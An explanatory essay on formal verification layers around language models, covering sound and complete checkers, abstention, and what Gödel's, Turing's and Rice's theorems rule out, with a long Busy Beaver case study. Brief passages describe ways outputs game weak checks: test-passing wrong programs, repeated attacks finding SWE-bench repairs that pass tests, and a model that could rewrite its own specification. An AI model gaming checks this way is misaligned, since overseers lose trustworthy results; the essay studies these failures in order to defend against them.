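# Can formal verification provably eliminate classes of language model errors? What Gödel's theorems and the halting problem do and do not rule out

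## What is a formal verification layer, and what would it mean for it to eliminate a class of errors?

A formal verification layer is a program placed around a language model that releases an output only if it passes a formal check. The check compares the output with a specification, a precise, machine-readable statement of what the output must satisfy. The start-up Harmonic has built a mathematics system, Aristotle, this way. Aristotle writes its answers as proofs in Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing proofs and checking them by machine), and shows the user only what Lean accepts. Harmonic's chief executive, quoted by VentureBeat, says that "we actually do guarantee that there's no hallucinations". A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or unsupported.

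Others hold that no such guarantee can exist, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem, results from the 1930s about what proofs and algorithms cannot do. The two sides can easily end up arguing about different claims, because "no errors" can mean either that no released answer contains an error of some defined kind, or that the system answers every question and is always right.

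### Why the model alone guarantees nothing

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. Training tunes these probabilities to fit a very large body of writing. No step checks the text against the world, or even against the rules of arithmetic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that errors arise naturally from minimizing cross-entropy, the training objective that measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the text, and that most mainstream evaluations then reward a confident guess over an admission of doubt.

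*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, describes asking three leading models of the time to translate a one-line C function that adds 1 to an integer into Python. All three produced the same obvious translation, with no warning that it changes the program's meaning. Python's integers grow without limit, while in C an integer that exceeds its maximum triggers undefined behaviour, so the program may wrap round, crash or do anything else. A newer model might well include the warning, but nothing in the sampling procedure guarantees it. A verification layer is meant to guarantee that such a change is caught.

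### Checks, tests and second opinions

A specification for a sorting program could require that, for every list of numbers, the program return the same numbers in ascending order. A formal check establishes, by calculation or proof, that the program does this for every list. Testing is weaker because it checks only some lists. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. The task is to write a program that recognizes prime numbers, and the only test is whether it answers "true" for 3. A program that answers "true" for 3 and "false" for everything else passes. Larger test suites catch more errors but can still miss some. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, cut measured pass rates by as much as 19 to 29 per cent,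 because some programs that had passed the original tests failed the expanded ones.

Asking a second model to judge the first gives an even weaker guarantee, because the same kind of process produces both the answer and the verdict. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one model used as a verifier accepted 33.6 per cent of the wrong answers, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. A rule-based checker accepted none of them, but it rejected 10.4 per cent of the right ones. Using a panel of judges helps less than one would hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied three frontier models from different companies, each 91 to 93 per cent accurate at picking the better of two responses. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and by the usual statistical correction they provided as much information as about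 1.4 independent judges. Agreement among models is evidence that an answer is right, and sometimes good evidence, but it is not proof.

### The layer step by step

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer with all the standard parts. The layer is meant to prove that an automatically controlled physical system, such as a robot, stays stable or never enters an unsafe state. Mathematicians prove these properties by finding a function that meets certain conditions. For example, the function might have to be positive or zero on all the starting states, negative on all the unsafe ones, and increasing over time whenever the system reaches a state where the function is zero. Finding such a function is hard and takes guesswork, so a language model proposes it.

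The model proposes a function, and a program tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, the program sends the reply back with an error message. Otherwise, it writes out the exact inequalities that the function must satisfy, and checkers try to prove each one. If every proof succeeds, the system releases the function as verified. If a checker finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the system passes the counterexample or the error messages to the model and asks for another proposal. If the budget runs out with nothing verified, the system reports that its search is exhausted. This outcome is called abstention, which means the layer refuses to release an answer because none passed the check.

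In the worked example of Cao and colleagues, the proposal produced four inequalities. Automatic solvers settled three. The fourth contained a cosine, and the only applicable solver could not settle it within its 30-second limit, so it went to a second model that writes Lean proofs. Two of those proofs failed and the third passed. The model could write only the proof, not the statement to prove, which matters because a model that could edit the statement could always replace it with one it can prove. The system also tests proposals on sample points before the real check to discard hopeless ones early, but Cao and colleagues say explicitly that passing this screen guarantees nothing.

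İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, traces this division of labour to control engineering in the 1990s, where designers put a fast but untrusted controller behind a simple verified one. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) applied it to language models, with external critics checking the model's guesses. İşcan's experiment shows why something outside the model should decide whether to release its output. A small model read descriptions of machines and proposed which sensor reading to use and with which sign, and a fixed set of rules released a plan only if both facts followed from the description. On 22 tasks that reached the model and had no valid answer, it produced a confident, invented plan 21 times, and the rules rejected all 21.

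Putting the proposal in checkable form can be as easy as reading a number, but it can also be very hard. A request in ordinary language has to be translated into logic, and the translation may be wrong. *FCP* (2026) describes a protocol for checking designs that models generate. The models translate the request into formal requirements, each accompanied by a verbatim quotation from the request. Ordinary deterministic code then reports whether each requirement holds, is violated or remains an open question. The quotation lets a person trace the requirement to its source, but the person must still judge whether the two mean the same thing.

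A check can run during generation or on the finished output. During generation, a program inspects the text as it grows and blocks every token that would break a rule, such as a letter where the format calls for a digit. Many layers use both kinds of check, because some properties can be checked only on the whole output. For example, a token filter can easily force a reply into the form "number × number", but a program can't do the multiplication until both numbers have been generated.

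### A layer that factorizes

Multiplication is enough to build a complete layer. Suppose a user asks a model to factorize a whole number greater than 1. The specification requires two whole numbers whose product is the user's number. The checker reads two numbers from the model's reply, multiplies them and compares the result with the user's number.

Suppose the request is to factor 91. The model proposes 7 × 14. The product is 98, so the checker rejects the proposal and the layer prompts the model again. The model then proposes 7 × 13, the product is 91, and the layer releases the answer. The model may have found 13 by luck, but that makes no difference to the check. The checker must take 91 from the request, because if the model could supply that number too, the reply 98 = 7 × 14 would pass as a true equation.

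On another run the model proposes 1 × 91. The product is right, so the layer releases it. The user has learned nothing, but the checker has made no mistake, because the reply meets the specification. The fault is in the specification, which should ask for a list of prime numbers whose product is the number sent. Under that specification, 1 × 91 fails because neither 1 nor 91 is prime. 7 × 13 still passes, after the checker confirms by a few trial divisions that both factors are prime. Because a whole number has only one prime factorization, apart from the order of the factors, the layer can no longer release a wrong answer or an uninformative one.

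Few specifications can be tightened so completely. *Flood and Harvest* (2026), a theoretical paper on machines that generate mathematics, proves a general counterpart of the 1 × 91 problem. A generator with a perfect verifier can output every valuable theorem and no falsehoods, which is impossible in some cases without the verifier. But the generator in that proof does this by outputting every true statement, including trivial ones, so its errors are worthless statements rather than false ones.

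The factorizing layer doesn't guarantee an answer. Suppose it is asked to factor the product of two secret 300-digit primes. The checker could confirm the right pair in a moment, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to find it. The checker would reject the model's guesses until the layer abstained.

### Sound checkers, complete checkers and coverage

A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that violates the specification, and complete if it accepts every output that meets it. Wilf and colleagues express this with sets. For a given request, Y is the set of outputs that meet the specification and Z is the set that the checker accepts. The checker is sound if Z is a subset of Y, and complete if Y is a subset of Z. The multiplying checker is both sound and complete. A test suite is generally unsound, as the program that recognizes only 3 showed.

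Program checkers usually aim for soundness and give up completeness, since no algorithm can decide every interesting question about what programs do. Wilf and colleagues work with Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. When Verus accepts a program, the program meets its specification for all inputs, provided that the trusted base is correct. The trusted base is everything the result depends on, such as the verifier itself, the compiler and the hardware. Verus may also reject a program that meets its specification. Often the programmer only has to add a hint, such as a statement of what stays true on each pass through a loop, for Verus to accept the same program.

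An incomplete checker rejects some good answers, while an unsound one accepts some bad ones, and retrying makes the second problem worse because each attempt is another chance to find a gap in the checker. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. A single attempt found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 18.4 per cent of the sampled tasks, and repeated attempts raised this to 28.5 per cent. If the checker is sound, a layer can retry as many times as it needs to and lose only time.

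Most formal checking relies on proof checkers or SMT solvers. A proof checker, such as the kernel of Lean (the small part that decides whether to accept a proof), goes step by step through a proof that somebody has supplied. An SMT solver, such as Z3, searches for values that satisfy a logical formula and returns "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown". To verify a claim, the user has the solver search for a counterexample, and "unsatisfiable" means that none exists. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that "satisfiable" comes with values that anyone can plug in, while a bare "unsatisfiable" leaves nothing to inspect. The user then has to trust a large program, and Z3 has had dozens of soundness bugs. This problem can be addressed with a certificate, which is extra data that lets a small, simple checker confirm the answer. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying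 Computations* (2013) describes the general pattern, in which a program returns a witness with each output and the user relies only on the checker. Philipp lets the checker reject some correct certificates, because this can lose valid answers but doesn't affect soundness.

A layer's coverage is the share of requests for which it releases an answer. The term comes from statistics, where *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines it as the probability that a classifier does not abstain. A complete checker does not guarantee high coverage. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) notes that the critics make such loops sound, but completeness depends on whether the model can generate the right candidates. In LLM2Cert, coverage was 60 per cent with a single proposal and no feedback, and retries raised it to about 77 per cent, or 81 of 105 problems.

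### Two guarantees

With these terms the two readings of "no errors" can take exact form. Write Released(x, y) for "the layer releases output y in reply to request x". A restricted guarantee for a class of errors E is a proof of this statement:

**For every request x and every output y: if Released(x, y), then y contains no error of class E.**

The proof has three steps: the layer releases only outputs the checker accepts; the checker is sound, so it accepts only outputs that meet the specification; and the specification rules out errors of class E. No step depends on the model, so the guarantee holds even if the model is poor or adversarial. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, proved the same point about compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. An unverified compiler combined with a verified validator that reports an error whenever it cannot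 confirm a translation gives as strong a guarantee as a compiler with a full correctness proof.

A universal guarantee is a proof of something else. Here x ranges over all questions, with no limit on subject, and the layer gives at most one answer to each:

**For every question x there is an answer y such that Released(x, y) and y is correct.**

The restricted guarantee applies only to answers the layer releases, while the universal guarantee also requires it to release one. A layer that rejects everything therefore satisfies the restricted guarantee for every class of errors but fails the universal guarantee at the first question. Leroy makes the same remark about a compiler that always reports an error, which by his definition is "verified, although useless".

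Real systems can come close to this. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, built a selector that releases an answer to a mathematics problem only when Lean proofs support it well enough to meet a statistical limit on errors, which is a weaker promise than a proof. When a weak model translated the problems into Lean, the selector, under the stricter of its two rules, abstained on every problem in all 20 random splits of the data. Under the same rule, a better translator gave Lean more proposals it could check, and the selector met the limit in 17 of the 20 splits and answered about 48 per cent of the problems, 98 per cent of them correctly.

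Harmonic's claim of "no hallucinations" is defensible if it means only that Aristotle gives no answer unless Lean has accepted a proof of the answer's formal statement. This does not guarantee that Aristotle will answer a given question, or that the formal statement matches what the user meant to ask.

Some layers guarantee an answer every time, within a limited domain, by keeping a reliable method as a fallback. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that a coding agent wrote under Rinard's supervision. Its optimization passes are unverified, but each produces a certificate along with its faster code, and a verified checker accepts or rejects the change. If the checker rejects it, the compiler keeps the slower code, which has its own proof of correctness, so every well-formed program is translated correctly. The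 factorizing layer could likewise fall back on trial division, which finds the factors of any number given enough time. The guarantee of an answer would then depend on the fallback, and the model would only make the layer faster. A universal guarantee would need such a fallback for every possible question.

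## What do the theorems of Gödel, Turing and Rice say?

Trial division works as a fallback for factorizing because it always finishes with the right answer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such method exists for some kinds of question. His best-known example is whether a computer program ever stops running. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, concern what formal theories can prove. Turing's theorem has the shortest proof, and the others follow from it or from the same trick, a program that refers to itself.

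### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually stops, and some programs never do, for example because they are stuck in a loop. Turing's theorem is that no algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether p halts on x for every program p and every input x.

Suppose somebody has written such an algorithm and called it `halts(p, x)`. Programs are text, so a program can take the text of another program, or its own text, as input. Now write this program:

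```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) is true:
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` returns "true" and stops if `halts` returns "false", so `halts` is wrong either way. Therefore no algorithm can do what `halts` was supposed to do. The argument doesn't depend on how `halts` works, so a cleverer algorithm or a faster computer wouldn't help.

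Turing's theorem rules out an algorithm that accepts every program, always finishes and always answers correctly with "halts" or "does not halt". It does not rule out an algorithm that may also answer "unknown". Such an algorithm could run each program for a minute, then answer "halts" if the program has stopped and "unknown" otherwise.

The proof also assumes unlimited memory. If the entire state of a program without input fits into one kilobyte, the program has at most 2^8192 possible states. It must either halt within that many steps or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. In principle, one could decide whether it halts by running it for that many steps, but the number has 2,467 digits.

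The theorem still holds for programs that take no input, because a programmer can write the input into the program. From here on, "p halts" refers to a program p without input.

### Decidable, semi-decidable and undecidable questions

A class of yes/no questions is decidable if one algorithm answers every question in the class correctly in finite time, and undecidable otherwise. "Is n prime?" is decidable because trial division answers it for every n, but "Does program p halt?" is undecidable.

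Anyone can still confirm a true claim that a program halts by running the program until it stops. A class is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every "yes" and never confirms a "no", although it may run forever when the answer is "no". Running a program can't confirm that it never halts, because it might always stop later. No algorithm can confirm every true claim that a program never halts. If one could, we could run it alongside any program p, and whichever finished first would tell us whether p halts.

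Many famous problems in mathematics come down to whether a particular program halts. Goldbach's conjecture, proposed in 1742 and still open, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first number that is not the sum of two primes. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) cites a version of this program that needs only 25 states on a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that Turing used in his proof. The program will eventually halt if the conjecture is false, but it will run forever if the conjecture is true, so running it can never prove the conjecture.

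Undecidability is a property of an infinite class of questions that a single algorithm would have to answer, so Goldbach's conjecture, as a single question, isn't undecidable in Turing's sense. One algorithm could just print "yes" and another just print "no". One of the two correctly answers whether the Goldbach program halts, although nobody knows which. Any finite list of questions is also decidable, since some table contains all the right answers and an algorithm can look them up. The undecidability of a class doesn't make any one question in it unanswerable, and mathematicians have proved for many programs that they halt or that they don't.

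### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning which output it gives for each input, or whether it runs forever and gives none. Rice proved that every such property is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do.

Take the property "never outputs 0". Suppose an algorithm could decide it for every program. Given any program p, write a new program q:

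```
q(y):
    run p and ignore its output
    return 0
```

If p halts, q reaches its last line and outputs 0 for every input y. If p runs forever, q outputs nothing, so it never outputs 0. So q has the property exactly when p doesn't halt. The supposed algorithm could therefore determine whether p halts by examining q, which Turing proved impossible. The argument doesn't require running q. Turning one problem into another in this way is called a reduction.

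The general proof changes only the last line of q. Suppose a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property in question. Some program r has the property, and the last line of q now returns r(y). Then q behaves like r if p halts and like the looping program if p doesn't, so deciding whether q has the property would decide whether p halts. If the looping program has the property, the same argument works with an r that lacks it.

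Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. It also doesn't apply to "stops within 1,000 steps on input 5", because two programs with the same outputs can take different amounts of time. Running the program for 1,000 steps is enough to check that property. The theorem also doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that the one-line program "return 1" never outputs 0.

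### Checking a proof and finding one

Gödel's theorems are about formal theories, each of which has a precise language, a set of axioms and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. The theory proves a sentence if a proof ends with it, and refutes a sentence if it proves the sentence's negation.

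A theory is computably axiomatized if a program can decide whether any given sentence is an axiom. Checking a proof in such a theory is decidable. A proof is a finite list of sentences, and a program can check that each one is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule of inference. The check always ends because the list is finite.

Finding a proof is harder. A program can generate every possible text, shortest first, and check whether each is a proof of the desired sentence. Provability is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that the program will eventually find a proof if one exists but may search forever if none does.

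For many theories, no algorithm can always determine whether a sentence has a proof. Suppose a theory is sound, meaning it proves only true sentences, and suppose it also proves every true sentence of the form "program p halts". The second requirement is modest, because the step-by-step record of a run that halts can be turned into a proof. Such a theory proves "p halts" exactly when p halts, so an algorithm that could always determine whether a proof exists would solve the halting problem.

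A limit on proof length makes the search finite but not practical. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10^100 texts of just 50 characters.

### The first incompleteness theorem

A complete theory proves or refutes every sentence of its language. No sound, computably axiomatized theory is complete if its language can express "p halts" for every program p. This is the version of Gödel's first theorem that follows most directly from Turing's theorem.

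To prove this, suppose there were a complete theory of this kind. The following algorithm would then solve the halting problem:

```
decide(p):
    for every text t, shortest first:
        if t is a proof of "p halts":
            return true
        if t is a proof of "p never halts":
            return false
```

If the theory were complete, the search would find a proof of either "p halts" or "p never halts" for every program p. The theory is sound, so the sentence it proved would be true, and the search would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so for some p the theory proves neither sentence. If the theory also proves every true claim that a program halts, this p never halts, and "p never halts" is a true sentence that the theory cannot prove.

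bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives a specific example. Let M be a program that searches for a proof that M never halts, and halts if it finds one. (M can refer to its own text because of a standard result called the recursion theorem.) If M halted, it would have found a proof of a false sentence, and a sound theory has no such proof. So M never halts, and the theory cannot prove it. Adding "M never halts" as a new axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged theory is still sound and computably axiomatized, and the same construction yields another program whose non-halting it cannot prove.

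Soundness is a strong assumption. A weaker one is consistency, which means only that the theory never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel's original proof needed a technical condition stronger than consistency, and in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed how to do without it. In his version, a theory is incomplete if it is consistent, is computably axiomatized and contains enough arithmetic to prove the result of every finite calculation. A program can again provide the proof:

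```
rosser():
    for every text t, shortest first:
        if t is a proof of "rosser outputs 0":
            output 1 and stop
        if t is a proof of "rosser does not output 0":
            output 0 and stop
```

If the search finds a proof of "rosser outputs 0", the program outputs 1 and stops. This is a finite calculation, so the theory also proves that the output is 1 and therefore not 0, which makes the theory inconsistent. If the search instead finds a proof of "rosser does not output 0", the program outputs 0. The theory proves this too, so it is again inconsistent. A consistent theory can therefore prove neither sentence, and the search never ends. This means "rosser does not output 0" is true, but the theory cannot prove it.

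*Gödel and the logical limits of AI*, an editorial in The Indian Express, gives the popular form of Gödel's result, that a consistent formal system that can model basic arithmetic cannot prove every truth of arithmetic or its own consistency. This is correct only if "formal system" implies that a program can recognize the axioms. A theory that took every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom would be consistent and complete, but no program could check its proofs. The result also requires the system to include enough arithmetic. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and an algorithm can decide all of its sentences.

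### The second incompleteness theorem

The second theorem is about whether a theory can prove its own consistency. The sentences of a theory of arithmetic are about numbers, so Gödel made consistency expressible by assigning a number to every sentence and every proof. "t is a proof of s" then becomes a relation between two numbers, which the theory can express using addition and multiplication.

Con(T) denotes the sentence "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in the theory T". It expresses that T is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. Con(T) is also a claim about a program that searches through all texts for a proof of 0 = 1 in T and halts if it finds one. Con(T) is true exactly when this program never halts.

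**If T is consistent and computably axiomatized, and contains a sufficient amount of arithmetic, then T does not prove Con(T).**

Here "sufficient" means somewhat more than Rosser's version requires. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction, is enough.

The proof uses the program `rosser`. As shown above, if T is consistent, then `rosser` does not output 0. The argument for this uses only facts about finite texts and finite calculations, and T contains enough arithmetic to prove all of them. So T proves "if Con(T), then rosser does not output 0". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove "rosser does not output 0", which a consistent T cannot do. So a consistent T cannot prove Con(T).

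The theorem doesn't prevent a different theory from proving that T is consistent. For example, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation of mathematics, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

The second theorem also shows that consistency is weaker than soundness. Suppose T is consistent, and add the axiom "T is inconsistent". The new theory is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of T's consistency in T, but its new axiom is false. A consistent theory can therefore prove false sentences, so Rosser's improvement covers theories that the version for sound theories does not.

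### The Busy Beaver: one class, many separate questions

The Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how these limits work in practice. It concerns Turing machines that read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape. A machine with n states has a table of instructions. For each state and each symbol it might read, the table gives the symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine halts if it reaches an entry with no instruction.

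Some n-state machines run forever when started on a tape of 0s. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any of those that halt. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running any n-state machine for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt. But each value of S is a single number, and Turing's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from finding a particular one.

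Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the basic method: list all the machines, simulate them, discard those that show signs of running forever, and record how long the rest take. The hard part is proving that each discarded machine runs forever.

There are 16,679,880,978,201 possible tables for five-state machines. Blanchard and colleagues avoided checking most of them individually by starting with an empty table and adding an instruction only when a machine needed it. If a machine loops after using three instructions, for example, the other seven make no difference, so one proof covers every way of filling them in. The researchers also skipped machines that differed only in the names of their states. This left 181,385,789 machines.

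The researchers then ran these machines through a series of deciders, which are programs that return "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown" for each machine. Machines marked "unknown" went on to the next decider. Turing's theorem rules out a decider that settles every machine of every size, but a combination of deciders can still settle every machine on a finite list.

Most of the deciders prove that a machine runs forever by finding a set of configurations. A configuration is the whole situation at one moment: the contents of the tape, the position of the machine on it and the current state. The set must meet three conditions:

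- it contains the starting configuration;
- whenever it contains a configuration, it contains the one that follows;
- it contains no configuration in which the machine halts.

If all three hold, the machine never leaves the set and therefore never halts. The set may include configurations that the machine never reaches, which often makes the set much simpler to describe than the machine's actual history.

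Finding a suitable set can take a lot of searching, but checking one is routine. For 17 machines, the final proof includes ready-made certificates instead of searching for them, and a verified checker confirms that they meet the conditions. A separate program had found most of these certificates by brute force.

None of the deciders could resolve thirteen of the machines, so contributors wrote an individual proof for each. One of them, Skelet #1, eventually settles into a repeating pattern, but only after about 5.4 × 10^51 steps, which is too many to run one at a time. The proof for Skelet #17, the last machine to be resolved, is almost 7,000 lines long.

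The result is S(5) = 47,176,870. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that halts after this many steps, but nobody had proved that this was the maximum for five-state machines that halt. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody ever would.

An anonymous contributor called mxdys released the proof in 2024. It is written for the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. Coq itself lists the machines and runs the deciders, and the proof establishes that the programs for both tasks are correct. The check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file containing the definitions and the statement of the theorem, rather than the tens of thousands of lines of proof.

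The value for six states is still unknown, and BusyBeaverWiki, the research community's reference site, gives only a lower bound. Using the same method, Blanchard and colleagues counted about 33 billion six-state machines, of which about 1,214 were unsolved when they wrote their paper. The site's monthly research summary, *TMBR* (2026), reports a further large reduction in unsolved machines in February 2026.

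Some of the remaining machines correspond to hard problems in number theory. One of them, Antihydra, can be described by a sequence of numbers that starts with 8. If a number x in the sequence is even, the next number is 3x/2, and if x is odd, the next is (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60. Antihydra halts if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

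Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so this looks extremely unlikely. Blanchard and colleagues treat the sequence as random and estimate the probability that Antihydra ever halts at about 4.84 × 10^−224394395. That is overwhelming evidence that it runs forever, but not a proof, and nobody has found one. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that such arguments can fail, because a poor random model can predict that a machine will certainly halt when a proof shows that it never does.

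Even an exact description of what a machine does may not settle whether it halts. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), reports on a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built around the language model Gemini. The system looked for patterns in simulations of six-state machines, proposed rules that describe many steps at once and proved the rules in Lean. It succeeded for 11 machines that had no documented analysis before, but it is still unknown whether any of them halts.

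**If ZF set theory is consistent, it cannot prove the value for machines with enough states.** One can build a Turing machine that searches through all proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever, but by the second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove that it does.

If the machine has k states, ZF cannot prove the value of S(k) either. If ZF proved that S(k) equals some number v, it could also prove, by a finite calculation, that the machine is still running after v steps. ZF could then prove that the machine never halts, and therefore that ZF is consistent.

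Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit machine for which ZF cannot settle whether it halts. It has k = 7,910 states, and their argument needed to assume the consistency of a theory stronger than ZF. Stefan O'Rear removed that assumption and soon reduced k to 748. Johannes Riebel then reduced it to 745, as Aaronson describes in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*.

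The record has since fallen to 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. The page lists a 432-state machine from August 2025 and machines with 335, 254, 230 and 215 states from October 2026. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine and used the language model Claude to write a formal proof for Rocq. The list relies partly on discoverers' own reports, so the record is less well established than the value of S(5).

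If the record holds, the smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value of S(n) lies between 6 and 215. ZF can prove the value of S(5), because the Coq proof uses only methods available in ZF. Aaronson has conjectured that this n is at most 20.

Logicians say that the value of S(215) is independent of ZF, and sometimes that it is "undecidable in ZF". Turing meant something different by "undecidable". S(215) is one definite number, and some very short algorithm prints a description of it, although nobody can identify that algorithm. Independence is also relative to a theory. If we add Con(ZF) to ZF as an axiom, the new theory immediately proves that the 215-state machine never halts. But to prove the value of S(215), it would also have to prove whether every other 215-state machine halts, including one that searches for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture.

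## Do these theorems rule out a verification layer?

Many of the worst errors in code written by language models are errors of behaviour, such as a program that never stops or one that deletes a file it should have kept. Rice's theorem covers most questions of this kind. It rules out a checker that answers such a question correctly for every program, but a verification layer that promises to release only well-behaved programs does not need one.

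### Sound, complete and certain to finish

If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, as with "stops on every input", no checker for that property can be sound, complete and certain to finish all at once for arbitrary programs.

Suppose a checker for P, a nontrivial property of program behavior, were sound, complete and guaranteed to finish on every program. Any program it accepted would have P, because the checker is sound, and any program it rejected would lack P, because a complete checker accepts every program that has P. The checker would therefore decide P for all programs, which Rice proved no algorithm can do.

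A checker that always finishes can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything. A checker that may run forever can be both sound and complete, but only for semi-decidable properties such as "stops on input 5". "Never outputs 0" is not semi-decidable, because a sound and complete checker for it could also confirm every true claim that a program never halts, which is impossible. In practice, a verification layer has a time limit, which makes a checker that might otherwise run forever incomplete.

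*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit from the user's side. Users would like a tool that can decide, fully automatically and in finite time, whether any given program has any given behavioural property, but no such tool can exist. Since a practical tool has to finish, its designers must settle for fewer decisions or less automation. Verus, for example, gives up some automation by relying on hints from programmers.

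Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, apply the argument to language models. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts and assume that the model can produce any finite text. A program that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one then exists exactly when the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, every sound checker (one that blocks all forbidden texts) also blocks infinitely many permitted texts, although engineers can keep improving it. If it wrongly blocked only finitely many, a programmer could list them as exceptions and produce a checker that makes no mistakes, which is impossible for an undecidable policy.

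### What a sound checker still guarantees

The positive result needs much less than a perfect checker.

**Suppose a checker always finishes and accepts only outputs that have property P. If a layer releases only what the checker accepts, every output it releases has P.**

This is a restricted guarantee, and its proof is as short as before. The layer releases only outputs that the checker accepted, and the checker accepts only outputs that have P, whatever produced them. The proof holds even if the checker sometimes fails to finish. If the checker always finishes and the model finishes each attempt, a layer with a fixed number of attempts eventually either releases an answer or abstains.

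In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro rely on the same point to argue that even the most powerful artificial general intelligence cannot fake safety by proving a false theorem. This is right if the proof checker is sound and the theorem expresses what people mean by safety.

A small termination checker shows how the positive result can hold for an undecidable property. Suppose the programs use whole numbers of any size, and loops are their only means of repetition. The checker accepts a program if every loop has this form:

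```
while i < n:
    (other instructions)
    i = i + 1
```

No other instruction in the loop may change `i` or `n`, though other loops can use different variable names. The loop may also contain loops of the same form. The checker only has to read through the text, so it always finishes.

The checker is also sound, meaning that every program it accepts stops on every input. Each pass through a loop reduces n − i by exactly 1, and the loop stops when n − i reaches 0. Each pass through an innermost loop finishes because it contains no further loops, so the innermost loops stop. The same reasoning then applies to each enclosing loop, from the inside outwards.

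The checker accepts this program, which adds up the whole numbers below n:

```
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + i
    i = i + 1
```

It rejects this one:

```
while n > 1:
    if n is even:
        n = n / 2
    else:
        n = n - 1
```

The rejected program also stops on every input, because n gets smaller on each pass. Starting from 6, it goes through 3 and 2 to 1. A better checker could accept it under a second rule, which covers loops where some variable decreases on every pass and the loop ends once that variable is small enough. But if we replace `n - 1` with `3 * n + 1`, the claim that the loop stops for every starting value becomes the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have studied since the 1930s without proving or refuting it. A sound checker that accepted this program would prove the conjecture.

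The rejected program also shows why the positive result doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem. If n is greater than 1, the loop always ends with n equal to 1, so the program does the same thing as this one:

```
if n > 1:
    n = 1
```

This version has no loops, so the checker accepts it. The two programs behave identically but get different verdicts because the checker examines how a program is written. Rice's theorem shows that "stops on every input" is undecidable, but it doesn't apply to "contains only loops of the permitted form", which is a property of the text. Every program that contains only permitted loops stops on every input, which is enough for the layer.

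In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody could contain a superintelligence, because an algorithm that could tell whether any given program would harm humans could also solve the halting problem. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, traces the core of this argument to Rice's theorem that no general procedure can decide a nontrivial property of behavior for every program. A checker can still approve some harmless programs and reject everything else, which arguments against verification often overlook.

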